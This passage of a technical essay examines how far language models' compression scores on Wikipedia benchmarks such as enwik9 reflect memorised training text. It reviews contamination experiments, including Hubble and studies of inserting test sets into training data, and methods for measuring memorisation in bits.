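| FLAC | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on enwik8 | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 1B | 62.2% | 24.9% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0% | 21.0% |

These are raw rates, and the first four compressors worked on unchunked data. Chinchilla 70B compresses images better than PNG, an image format, and audio better than FLAC, an audio format. On random bytes, which no compressor should be able to shrink, its rate was 100.8%. Delétang and colleagues say some websites might contain images or audio encoded as text, but they think this is unlikely to explain the image and audio results.

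The abstract of Delétang and colleagues' paper gives lower figures for Chinchilla 70B than the table does, 43.4% rather than 48.0% for images and 16.4% rather than 21.0% for speech. This discrepancy appears in both the ICLR 2024 version and the latest one. The gap is exactly 4.6 points in both cases, which looks like a change in how they counted some fixed overhead per byte. Chinchilla compresses images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC on either set of figures, but the table's figures are the more cautious ones to quote.

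Delétang and colleagues propose in-context learning as the explanation, meaning that a model picks up patterns from its input without changing its parameters. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a model can learn this after a few dozen bytes. The model's compression rate does improve over the course of a chunk. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding is Compression*, found a similar ability in another text model, Meta's LLaMA3-8B. Without any training on audio, it compressed LibriSpeech to 22.5%, against 31.0% for FLAC.

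The result for images is weaker than it sounds. Chinchilla 1B compresses images less well than PNG, an old format. A larger Chinchilla model beats PNG by ten points, but its lead over the newer WebP format might be only about one point. Li and colleagues list PNG at the equivalent of 59.9% and WebP at 49.0% on a sample of colour photographs from ImageNet, although their test used different pictures from Chinchilla's. They got a much better rate, 20.9%, with an image model called iGPT. But iGPT was trained on a vast collection of images, so testing it on images raises the same question of overlap as testing Chinchilla on Wikipedia.

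Compressing kinds of data that were absent from training also seems to need a large model. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained networks of up to about 20 million parameters on 165 GB of text, images, audio or mixtures of these. The networks compressed new data of the kinds they had trained on very well, even when their weights were counted in the compressed size, but they failed to beat standard compressors on any other kind.

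The forum post *Scaling laws for LLM based data compression* tracked how well Pythia models, all trained on a text collection called the Pile, compressed images and speech as training progressed. Between step 1,000 and step 143,000, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's compression rate fell from 64.3% to 43.6% on images and from 75.2% to 38.5% on speech, so training on text had made it better at predicting pixels and sound. The figures seem to depend heavily on the set-up, though. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model compresses images to 44.0%, far better than Chinchilla 1B, but does much worse than Chinchilla on speech.

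Large text models therefore have some predictive ability that cannot come from stored copies of the test, which is good evidence that they do more than recite. This does little to show whether the 8.3% figure depends on memorisation, because predicting pixels from their neighbours is a different skill from predicting an encyclopedia. A model could be able to predict pixels and still have memorised a good part of Wikipedia.

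### Untrained and pretrained compressors

Another approach is to compare models that trained beforehand with programs that could not have, such as NNCP and CMIX, which learn as they compress. CMIX combines thousands of simple predictors with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. Mahoney lists it as compressing enwik9 to 108,244,767 bytes, or 10.8% of the original size, just behind NNCP.

The decompressor contains any tuning to enwik9 that Mahoney's rules allow. It takes up 0.28 MB for CMIX and 0.63 MB for NNCP, so prior knowledge of the text can have lowered their compression rates by at most 0.03 and 0.06 percentage points, respectively.

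*StateSMix* (2026), which describes another compressor that learns as it goes, states that NNCP stores about 10 MB of weights in its output. This must be a mistake, because NNCP's whole output for enwik8 is 14.9 MB. That would leave about 4.9 MB for the text, which is far smaller than any known program can achieve.

Three well-known systems use pretrained models instead. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) uses Meta's LLaMA-7B. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses RWKV, a recurrent network with 169 million parameters. Li and colleagues' LMCompress uses LLaMA3-8B for text, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on the same kind of text as the test.

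| System | Test text | Rate | Possible overlap | What the authors did about it | Weights counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNCP | enwik9 | 10.7% | At most 0.63 MB, in the program | Started with an untrained network | None to count |
| CMIX | enwik9 | 10.8% | At most 0.28 MB, in the program | Learned during compression | None to count |
| LLMZip | Part of text8 | 8.9% | Likely | Called the score optimistic and tested a newly posted book | No |
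| ts_zip | enwik9 | 13.5% | Possible | Nothing stated | No |
| LMCompress | Medical abstracts and EU law | Just over a third of the best older compressor's | Possible | Kept the fine-tuning text out of the test | No |

text8 is 100 MB of Wikipedia reduced to lowercase letters and spaces. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a million tokens of it, about 4.6 million characters, and got 0.7101 bits per character. They noted that LLaMA had apparently trained on Wikipedia and that the result was therefore probably optimistic. For comparison they took 100,000 tokens from J. Frank Dobie's *Legends of Texas*, which Project Gutenberg had posted on 25 May 2023, after LLaMA's release, and cleaned the text in the same way. The book took 0.8426 bits per character, or 10.5%, which is 19% more than Wikipedia.

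The 19% difference may understate or overstate how much recall improved the Wikipedia score. The book dates from 1924, so LLaMA could have trained on another copy or on quotations from it, in which case the true effect of overlap would be larger. The effect would be smaller if Texan folk tales are harder to predict than an encyclopedia. Differences in predictability between texts can be very large. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues ran Bellard's compressor, which had no prior training, on 1 GB of Reddit posts and got a compression rate of 20.4%, nearly twice its rate on enwik9.

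Valmeekam and colleagues also varied how much preceding text LLaMA could use. With 31 tokens instead of 511, both texts needed almost 30% more bits, and the gap between them stayed at 19%. If recall caused most of the gap, and required a long passage of preceding text, the gap should have been larger with 511 tokens. The unchanged gap is slight evidence against recall as the main cause, though 31 tokens may be enough to trigger recall of many articles.

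Running the same untrained compressor on both texts would have given some idea of their relative difficulty, but Valmeekam and colleagues report zlib's result only for the book (2.8 bits per character), not for their sample of text8. Bellard's figures for *ts_zip* do allow such a comparison between two public-domain books that are standard test files, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The ordinary compressor xz needs 2.717 bits per byte for the Hardy novel and 2.551 for *Alice*, which is 6% less. ts_zip needs 1.431 for the Hardy novel and 1.142 for *Alice*, which is 20% less.

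This result could arise because the network partly memorised *Alice*, which people constantly copy and quote, or because *Alice* is easier to compress in ways that xz can't detect, since xz only looks for repeated strings and doesn't model grammar or plot. Comparing against an untrained compressor removes only some of the difference in difficulty.

ts_zip's weights would also change its standing if they counted. At 8 bits per parameter they take up about 169 MB, which would raise its rate on enwik9 from 13.5% to 30.4%, only slightly better than gzip's.

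Li and colleagues tested LMCompress on abstracts from the medical database PubMed and on European Union legal texts. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on the first 64 MB of each collection, used the next 16 MB for validation and tested on the rest. This split keeps the test text out of the fine-tuning data, apart from any passages that recur within a collection. However, both collections are public, so Meta may already have used the test text to train LLaMA3. Li and colleagues mention no check for this overlap in their description of the experiment.

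Fine-tuning improved the compression of the legal texts by 38.4% and that of the medical abstracts by only 8.5%. Perhaps many of the abstracts were already in LLaMA3's training data, so fine-tuning could add little. Or perhaps EU law has more stock phrases, and 64 MB of text is enough for the model to learn them.

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues limited overlap with a pretrained model most clearly, by taking their test data from different sources than their training data. They trained text models mostly on Wikipedia, along with books, patents and scientific papers, and then used them to compress the Reddit posts. The best model reached 21.7% with its weights counted, slightly worse than the 20.4% of Bellard's untrained compressor and much better than LZMA2's 28.6%. A pretrained model therefore did about as well on unfamiliar text as one that learned only from the test file, when its weights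 were counted.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Among recent systems, tufazip and the Hutter Prize entries compress all of enwik9 and include everything needed for decompression in the total size. Systems built on large pretrained models are slow, so researchers usually test them on a small part of the file. *Llamazip* (2025), which uses Meta's LLaMA 3, samples ten batches of 100,000 tokens, about a third of a percent of the 288 million in enwik9.

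*Llamazip* also treats unusually good compression as a sign that a document was in the training data, but it is hard to decide what counts as unusual. Its average of 2.07 bits per character is more than twice what LLMZip needed for the Dobie book, which Valmeekam and colleagues had chosen because it was new online, so a threshold that works for one system would be useless for the other. A very predictable document also compresses well whether or not a model has seen it.

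*Diffuse to Compress* (2026) tests LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It compares LLaDA with Llama-3.1-8B. The final test uses the first 10 MB of enwik8, following earlier work. At two bytes per parameter, the Llama model is 1,600 times as large as this sample, so its size puts no useful limit on how much of the test text its weights could contain. The researchers had also used the first 1 MB to compare versions of their method, so a tenth of the final test text had already influenced the design.

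*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) removed the markup, templates and metadata from enwik9, kept the 136,572 articles with at least 100 words, and compressed them using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights fine-tuned on groups of similar texts. This is a reasonable test of whether adapters help, but the cleaned articles are a different text from the file in Mahoney's benchmark.

### Which comparisons survive overlap

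8.3% is the right figure for someone who already has Chinchilla and wants to store enwik9, whether or not recall of training text contributed to it. How useful the figure is as a measure of intelligence depends on what it is compared with.

If Chinchilla could only match gzip's 32.3% on unfamiliar text, it would need to have memorised about three quarters of enwik9 to average 8.3%. This is very unlikely, because LLaMA-7B, a tenth of Chinchilla's size, compressed the Dobie book to 10.5%, while zlib, which uses the same method as gzip, compressed it to 35%. Even if memorisation explained the whole difference between LLaMA's scores on Wikipedia and on the book, most of the lead over gzip would remain.

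Chinchilla's lead over NNCP is only 2.4 points, and memorising 23% of the chunks could account for all of it. Training on far more text than NNCP could also produce that lead without memorisation. Chinchilla 70B and Llama 2 7B differ by 0.6 points, which would take even less memorisation, and they had different training data, so their enwik9 scores can't establish which better predicts new text.

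Comparisons within the Pythia family are somewhat safer because every model saw the same text, though larger models may have memorised more of it. On the first 4 MB of enwik8, the final rates improve from 17.5% for the 70-million-parameter model to 11.5% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The smallest model reached its best rate, 17.0%, at step 32,000 and then got slightly worse on both Wikipedia and images. If it had been steadily memorising Wikipedia, its text score should have kept improving while its image score declined, so memorisation probably contributed little to its text score. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's text score kept improving until step 128,000, but so did its image score, and memorised Wikipedia text could not have helped it compress images.

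## Experiments that insert known text into training data

To measure the effect of overlap directly, researchers need two models that differ only in whether their training data contained the test text. Nobody has published a version of Chinchilla trained without Wikipedia, but several groups have run equivalent experiments on smaller models by adding chosen texts to the training data a known number of times. The most thorough set of such models is *Hubble* (2025), which Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems.

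### The design of Hubble

The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text. The standard version is a filtered collection of web pages. The perturbed version inserts extra texts between the documents but keeps the documents and their order almost the same.

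The insertions most relevant to compression are 1,000-character passages from popular books on Project Gutenberg, obscure books with fewer than 100 downloads, and Wikipedia articles written after the web collection ended. Wei and colleagues also inserted invented biographies, court records, chat logs, benchmark questions with their answers, and one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases. To keep the copy counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the longer insertions and dropped any short insertions that the web pages already contained.

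Each text in Hubble was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. In ordinary training data, the texts that people copy most may also be the easiest to predict, which was the problem with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Random assignment means that passages inserted 256 times are not inherently easier to predict, on average, than those never inserted, apart from chance differences. The standard models, trained without the insertions, provide a second check. The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. The perturbed models did about as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

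### How many copies it takes to shorten the code

Wei and colleagues plot each model's log-probability for the passages divided by their length, which is the code length per token or byte with its sign changed. They do not state which unit they used, so their curves cannot safely be converted to bits per byte. For the obscure books, they also report how often a passage that went into the training data has a lower loss, meaning a shorter code for its length, than one that did not. If training had no effect, this would be about 50%.

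| Copies in 500 billion tokens | 8B model | 1B model | Standard 8B model, which saw no copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 50.4% | 48.6% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 55.2% | 49.5% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 73.0% | 54.0% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.9% | 54.5% |

The last column shows how far the figures can differ from 50% by chance. A single copy had hardly any effect on either model. With 64 copies, almost every inserted passage had a shorter code in the 8B model than almost every passage left out. The 1B model needed 64 copies to match the 8B model's result with 16, so on these books a roughly sevenfold increase in parameters had the same effect as a fourfold increase in copies. The percentages show how reliably the code got shorter, but not by how many bits.

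Given the same number of copies of a text, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised it less than models trained on 100 billion on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the training set. They compared only two sizes, so it is uncertain whether five times as much training text requires exactly five times as many copies for the same memorisation.

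It takes fewer copies of a text to change a model's loss on it than to make the model recite it. Four copies of Wikipedia passages were enough to measurably change the loss on them in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens. When Wei and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens and asked for the next 100, exact reproduction became more common only at 16 copies. A model can therefore compress a text unusually well without being able to recite it, and a check for recitation would miss part of the effect of overlap on a compression score.

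The sentence pairs show that the models memorised wording as well as content. They began to prefer the inserted sentence to its paraphrase after as few as four copies of it. A book's popularity made less difference than Wei and colleagues had expected. The 1B model memorised popular and obscure books about equally well, and the 8B model memorised popular ones only slightly better, even though the web pages presumably discuss them more.

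The invented biographies all follow one template. The perturbed models learned it from the biographies in their training data, so they gave higher probabilities than the standard models even to biographies with no copies there. This is generalisation by the definition used here, though an easy kind, and models could learn a template from Wikipedia's articles on French communes in the same way. One of the inserted benchmarks accidentally had a similar problem. Many of its questions shared a first sentence with another question, so the perturbed models scored above 50% on questions they had supposedly never seen, while the standard models scored close to zero.

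Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found that models needed fewer repetitions to memorise passages that zlib could compress a lot. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, gave open models 100 tokens from their training data and compared the next 50 tokens they generated with the original. They grouped the passages by the number of edits needed to correct the model's version, then calculated the entropy of the tokens in each group. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between entropy and edits across the groups was 0.945. For individual passages in a smaller model, it was only around 0.6.

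Low-entropy text is also easier to guess without having seen it, and Huang and colleagues did not compare their results with those of a model that had never seen the passages. Still, if models do memorise predictable text first, this limits how much memorisation can distort a compression score, because predictable text already takes few bits to encode and memorising it cannot save many.

These results support removing duplicates from training data, which Lee and colleagues recommended in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). By the Hubble figures, reducing 64 copies of a passage to one would remove almost all the measurable effect. Near copies that escape the filter would still contribute to memorisation, as Shilov and colleagues' experiments showed.

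### How much later training erases

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. In checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), the log-probability of Wikipedia passages inserted 256 times rose during the insertions, peaked after the last copy, and then fell. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than texts with the same number of copies spread over the whole of training.

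An earlier experiment by Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), followed this forgetting for longer. They measured training in multiples of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla researchers recommended. For their model of 124 million parameters, one multiple is about 2.5 billion tokens. They inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times during the second multiple, then continued training on new text. The gap in loss between inserted and held-out questions was largest at the end of the second multiple and then narrowed. By the seventh, the model answered both groups equally well.

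Models seem to need new text to forget inserted text. When Bordt and colleagues instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens after the second multiple, the gap in loss stopped narrowing before it reached zero. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but 87% of that gain disappeared during the next 13% of the remaining training.

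Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard step in training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. With learning rate γ and decay setting λ, the step multiplies each parameter by 1 − γλ. What remains at step t₂ of a change made at step t₁ is therefore

w = (1 − γλ at step t₁ + 1) × … × (1 − γλ at step t₂)

If γλ were always 0.00001, for instance, 37% of the change would remain after 100,000 steps and less than 1% after 500,000. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this formula alone implies. Bordt and colleagues therefore used it as a cautious estimate for models too large to retrain, and concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate for Llama assumes a decay setting of 0.1. It also ignores the indirect influence of early text, which changes the model and so affects every later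 update.

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so copies of a Wikipedia article would arrive throughout training, including near the end. Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spaced copies raised accuracy more than copies concentrated at the start or end of training. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, also found that spreading copies out had the largest lasting effect. Hubble's stronger result for the last quarter does not fully agree with these findings, perhaps because its insertions continued until training ended. The effect of early text fades in all three experiments, but this gives little protection against overlap with a source that a developer has mixed evenly into the data.

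### Text seen once and later recalled

Duan and colleagues reported that models retain some memorised text as training continues. They studied text already in the training data, rather than inserting their own, using Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two models whose developers published the exact order of that data. They selected passages that had occurred only once, early in training, and that zlib could shrink by no more than a fifth. At a series of checkpoints, they gave the model 32 tokens of each passage and had it generate the next 64, always taking the most probable token. They then counted the edits needed to turn its output into the original text.

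The average number of edits neither rose nor fell as training continued, but the number for individual passages fluctuated. By step 19,000, the model could continue some passages that it could not continue at step 10,000, although it had not seen them again. Adding random noise to the parameters could also make the model able to continue a passage again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories, and suggest that later training acts like noise, hiding a memory at some checkpoints without erasing it.

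A steady average is weak evidence against forgetting, because the model never memorised the great majority of these passages and so had little to forget. It is also doubtful how much of the recalled text came from a single exposure. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training over time, argues that apparent cases of one-exposure memorisation are often reconstructions of templates or frequent phrases.

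Two examples printed by Duan and colleagues fit that description. In a blog's disclaimer, the model recovers a stock sentence about checking claims with the manufacturer but gets the blog's own closing sentence wrong. For an automated Spanish message from an Ubuntu chat channel, one later checkpoint produces a different version, with a command that the original passage lacks. That version presumably appeared in other chat logs in the training data. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis without any passage that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another, but that filter would not remove shorter stock phrases.

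Letting a model write its own continuation also exaggerates small changes in memory. Suppose that the correct token's probability falls from 51% to 49% and a wrong token overtakes it. The model then outputs the wrong token, and everything after it may differ from the original. In compression the model always receives the correct preceding text, so the same change adds only 0.06 bits to the code length. Code length should therefore fluctuate much less than recitation, and should also detect memories that recitation misses. Duan and colleagues use the model's loss to test for such latent memories.

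### Code length and test scores respond differently

Most contamination experiments measure how well models answer questions, and contamination may change this much more or much less than it changes code length. An early example, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), added either the text of test questions alone or the text with the prompt and correct answer to the training data of small GPT-2 models. Including the answers substantially improved test performance.

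Bordt and colleagues extended this to seven multiple-choice benchmarks and models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, trained at the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model correctly answered 52.1% of held-out questions, 67.6% of those that appeared four times in its training data and 95.4% of those that appeared 144 times. For the 124-million-parameter model, the figures were 42.2%, 48.1% and 96.5%. When they trained the small model on 15 times the recommended amount of text, even 12 copies of a question had no measurable effect on accuracy. Its code lengths for those questions may still have been shorter than normal, because a model can encode a question's text in several fewer bits without changing which option it ranks first.

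Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured both loss and score in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition mathematics problems with written solutions. Models trained on ten copies or fewer solved almost none of the problems, like models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to its maximum. It collapsed when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions rather than learned how to solve the problems.

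The loss fell much sooner than the score rose. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it with the formula

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, and C₀ and α are fitted constants. E was 3.594 without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Dividing by ln 2 gives 5.19 and 0.05 bits per token. They provide no byte count for the problems, but at an assumed 3 bytes per token these would be about 1.7 and 0.017 bits per byte. With even one copy, almost all the models got below 3.594, so by this formula a single copy was worth more than unlimited computing power.

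That conclusion depends on extrapolating a curve from five very small models to infinity. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to a perplexity of 36, and it seems implausible that an unlimited model could do no better on mathematical solutions. One copy of the test set contains 1.4 million tokens of competition mathematics, which may teach a small model the notation and style as well as the particular solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training an uncontaminated model further on MATH's separate training problems also reduced its loss on the test. A comparison with held-out problems from the same source, like Hubble's held-out passages, would have separated learning the notation and style from memorising the solutions.

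The same further training increased the test loss for models that had seen more than ten copies, because it overwrote memorised solutions and the models didn't learn enough general mathematics to compensate. If the model that LMCompress fine-tuned had already memorised some of the test text, fine-tuning could hide some of that overlap by weakening the memory. This weakening might also be one reason fine-tuning helped so little on medical abstracts, though Li and colleagues' results can't confirm this.

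New web text also diluted the contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the recommended amount of text. The extra text reduced test loss in models with little contamination but increased it in heavily contaminated ones. The increase began at 32 copies of the test data in the 34-million-parameter models and at one copy in the 93-million-parameter models.

The method of choosing tokens from a model's output affects the score but not the code length. Randomly sampling tokens at the model's own probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, reduced scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models. In the earlier example, the memoriser gives each of the 240 tokens after the first ten a probability of 95%. Always taking the most probable token reproduces the passage perfectly, but random sampling gets all 240 right only about once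 in 220,000 attempts. The code for those tokens is 18 bits long in both cases.

Kocyigit and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on up to 325 billion tokens of text, into which they had inserted translation tests. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its words with those of a reference translation. When they inserted each original together with its translation, scores rose by up to 9 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one, and more copies usually produced larger gains. Improvements on a later, uncontaminated test were up to 26 points smaller on average, so most of the gain did not come from better translation.

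Inserting only the reference translations had a small and inconsistent effect on BLEU. A model that has stored an English sentence doesn't necessarily reproduce it when given the German original. In a compression test, the model is given the beginning of the English sentence, which is a much better cue. Kocyigit and colleagues did not measure loss, but the same copies that left BLEU almost unchanged could well have shortened the code for the English text. Timing had a large effect on the scores. One early burst of 100 copies raised BLEU by about 70 points, of which about 40 remained after 100,000 more steps. For three languages that were almost absent from the rest of the training data, even 100 copies did not raise the scores.

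Hubble includes similar cases. WinoGrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to. When Wei and colleagues inserted its questions in one format and tested models on them in another, more copies sometimes lowered accuracy. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did only as well as random guessing on the original questions. Models trained on paraphrased biographies, however, could still supply a person's birthplace or university, and given only the name, the 8B model did better than one trained on exact copies. Varied repetition can thus be better for learning the facts in a text, even though exact repetition helps a model to predict the text itself.

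### From inserted passages to Wikipedia

None of these experiments used a model as large as Chinchilla, and the amount of contamination varied widely. In Schaeffer and colleagues' smallest model, 316 copies of the MATH test set made up about 65% of the training text, more than any developer would include by accident. Hubble is closer to real training, where any one article is a tiny part of the data.

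Hubble's results can give a rough idea of how many copies of a passage Chinchilla would have needed to show similar effects. Hubble's 8B model showed a clear effect with 16 copies in 500 billion tokens and an almost universal one with 64. At the same frequencies, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would contain about 45 and 179 copies. Chinchilla is also more than eight times as large as the Hubble model. If that difference again has the same effect as a fourfold increase in copies, it would need only about 11 and 45. The same calculation gives about 120 and 480 copies for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 70B. These adjusted figures extrapolate over both training data and model size, and could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

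Chinchilla has enough capacity to store all of enwik9. It could hold roughly 31 GB at Morris and colleagues' estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and the best compressors reduce enwik9 to 100 MB. Whether it memorised a particular passage depends more on how often that passage occurred in the training data. Articles on famous subjects may have dozens of copies on sites that mirror or quote Wikipedia, while an article on a small village probably has few. A developer can also choose to train on Wikipedia several times. Many of the copies would be later revisions of the text in enwik9, which have less effect than exact copies.

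If Chinchilla's compression rate on unseen Wikipedia text were 10%, complete memorisation of about 18% of the chunks would explain its observed rate of 8.3%. The Hubble results suggest that this much complete memorisation is unlikely, but they also show that a model's loss on a passage falls before the model can reproduce it. Slightly better compression of a large part of Wikipedia could lower the average just as much, and testing whether the model can reproduce articles would not detect it.

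The set-ups differ in other ways too. Each Hubble insertion was a separate document, so the model was always trained on the passage from its first word. The enwik9 chunks usually begin mid-article and still contain their markup, which probably makes recall harder. But an ordinary Wikipedia article has related pages, translations and quotations that reinforce it, while an isolated passage from an obscure novel has almost none.

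Wei and colleagues have published Hubble's models, the inserted passages and the number of copies of each. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore calculate bits per byte for the Wikipedia passages at every level from 0 to 256 copies. These measurements would replace much of the guesswork for models of that size.

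## Measuring memorised information separately from generalisation

The Hubble researchers could separate memorisation from general skill because they had chosen which passages went into the training data. People who test a finished model usually have only the model and a text. Morris and colleagues proposed a way to measure in bits how much memorisation and general skill each contribute, and used it to estimate how much text a model can store.

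### Subtracting a reference model

One of their examples is a training document that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that later writes those digits may have stored them, or it may be able to do the multiplication. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the tested model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the source. The unintended memorisation of a text x is

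K(x given the reference) − K(x given the reference and the tested model)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. The difference is the number of bits that the tested model saves someone who already has the reference model. Whatever else the tested model holds about x counts as generalisation.

In practice they replace K with code lengths. L_ref is the code length under the reference model and L_test the code length under the tested model. When both models are available, they take whichever gives x the higher probability:

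unintended memorisation ≈ L_ref(x) − min(L_ref(x), L_test(x))

This is the tested model's saving over the reference, or zero if it saves nothing. Suppose that a reference model codes the 1,000-byte passage from the earlier example in 800 bits and the tested model codes it in 50. The unintended memorisation is 750 bits. If the tested model needed 820 bits, it would be zero. (A real encoder would need one more bit to tell the decoder which model it had used.)

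Morris and colleagues also prove that, for independent texts, the amounts of information memorised from individual texts cannot add up to more than the total information in the model. Their sum is therefore a lower bound on what the model has stored, and they used this bound to measure capacity.

### How much random text a model can store

The capacity experiments used text with nothing to generalise from. Each token was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried exactly 11 bits, and a string of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. The perfect reference for this text is known, and it gives every token the same probability. If a model codes one of the strings in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored something about that string.

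In one experiment, models of the GPT-2 type, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, trained for a million steps on random strings, in sets of various sizes. The models memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total number of stored bits rose to a plateau. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete strings.

The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 in the 32-bit format float32, so doubling the storage for each parameter added only 9% to the capacity. Morris and colleagues' headline figure is about 3.6 bits per parameter, and individual models ranged from 2.9 to 4.2.

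These are lower bounds, since training may not find the best way to store the strings. Tan, Du and Feng repeated the experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), using a model of 2.2 million parameters first trained on Wikipedia text. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slightly. For 1,024 random strings the model had never seen, the same calculation stayed below 0.25 bits per string, so on random text the method measures almost no memorisation where there is none.

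Tan and colleagues mainly studied adapters attached to models whose weights stayed fixed. Two adapters of nearly equal size differed by 51% in storage per parameter, depending on which layers they modified. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes an experiment that used random labels instead of random text, with small networks, the smallest of which stored at most about 5,000 bits. Estimated storage was only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

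| Experiment | What stored the data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Whole models | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | Whole models | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Whole model, 2.2 million parameters | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Adapter on that model, 197,000 parameters | 3.40 |
| Tan and colleagues | Adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 550,000 parameters | 2.53, still rising |
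| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Very small networks, random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

The figure of 3.6 is well supported for small models trained for a very long time on random tokens, but it does not apply to every network and every kind of data.

### Real text and the limits of storage

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 64-token pieces of FineWeb, the web page collection that Parameter Golf also used. They removed duplicates again after cutting up the pages, because 1% to 2% of the pieces would otherwise have been repeats. They used two reference models. One was the same size as the tested model but trained on the whole dataset. The other, which they call an oracle, was the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation text and could be much larger than the tested model.

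Models trained on small datasets mostly memorised them. As the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, the model's loss on unseen text rose. Once the data exceeded that capacity, this loss fell quickly. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, which forces it to find general patterns.

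Unintended memorisation, measured against the oracle, rose with dataset size and then declined. Part of this decline results from how the measure is defined. A small model trained on a lot of text predicts most passages worse than a large oracle does, so the formula gives zero for those passages even if the small model has stored information about them.

The extraction results don't depend on a reference model. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training text from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew, the success rate fell to the rate for unseen texts, which was above zero, so generalisation could account for all the remaining successes. In other cases the models could not complete any training text, but their losses still separated training text from unseen text with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.97.

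### When the reference model has seen the text

The reference models in the FineWeb experiments trained on a superset of the tested model's data. If both models have memorised a passage, the formula counts the shared memorisation as generalisation. The following table uses invented figures for a passage that an equally capable model would code in 800 bits if it had never seen the passage.

| Situation | L_ref | L_test | Measured memorisation | True memorisation |
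|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested model memorised it | 800 | 50 | 750 | 750 |
| Both memorised it | 60 | 50 | 10 | 750 |
| The reference memorised it better | 40 | 50 | 0 | 750 |
| Neither memorised it, but the reference is worse at English | 900 | 800 | 100 | 0 |

The error was probably small in Morris and colleagues' experiments, because they had removed duplicates and a model that trains on far more text than it can hold retains very little about each piece. Wikipedia is a much harder case because nearly every large model has trained on it and on many of its copies, so one company's model is a poor reference for another's. A reference model not trained on Wikipedia would avoid this problem, but it would probably also have learned less about the subjects an encyclopedia covers, and the formula would count the tested model's better knowledge of them as memorisation.

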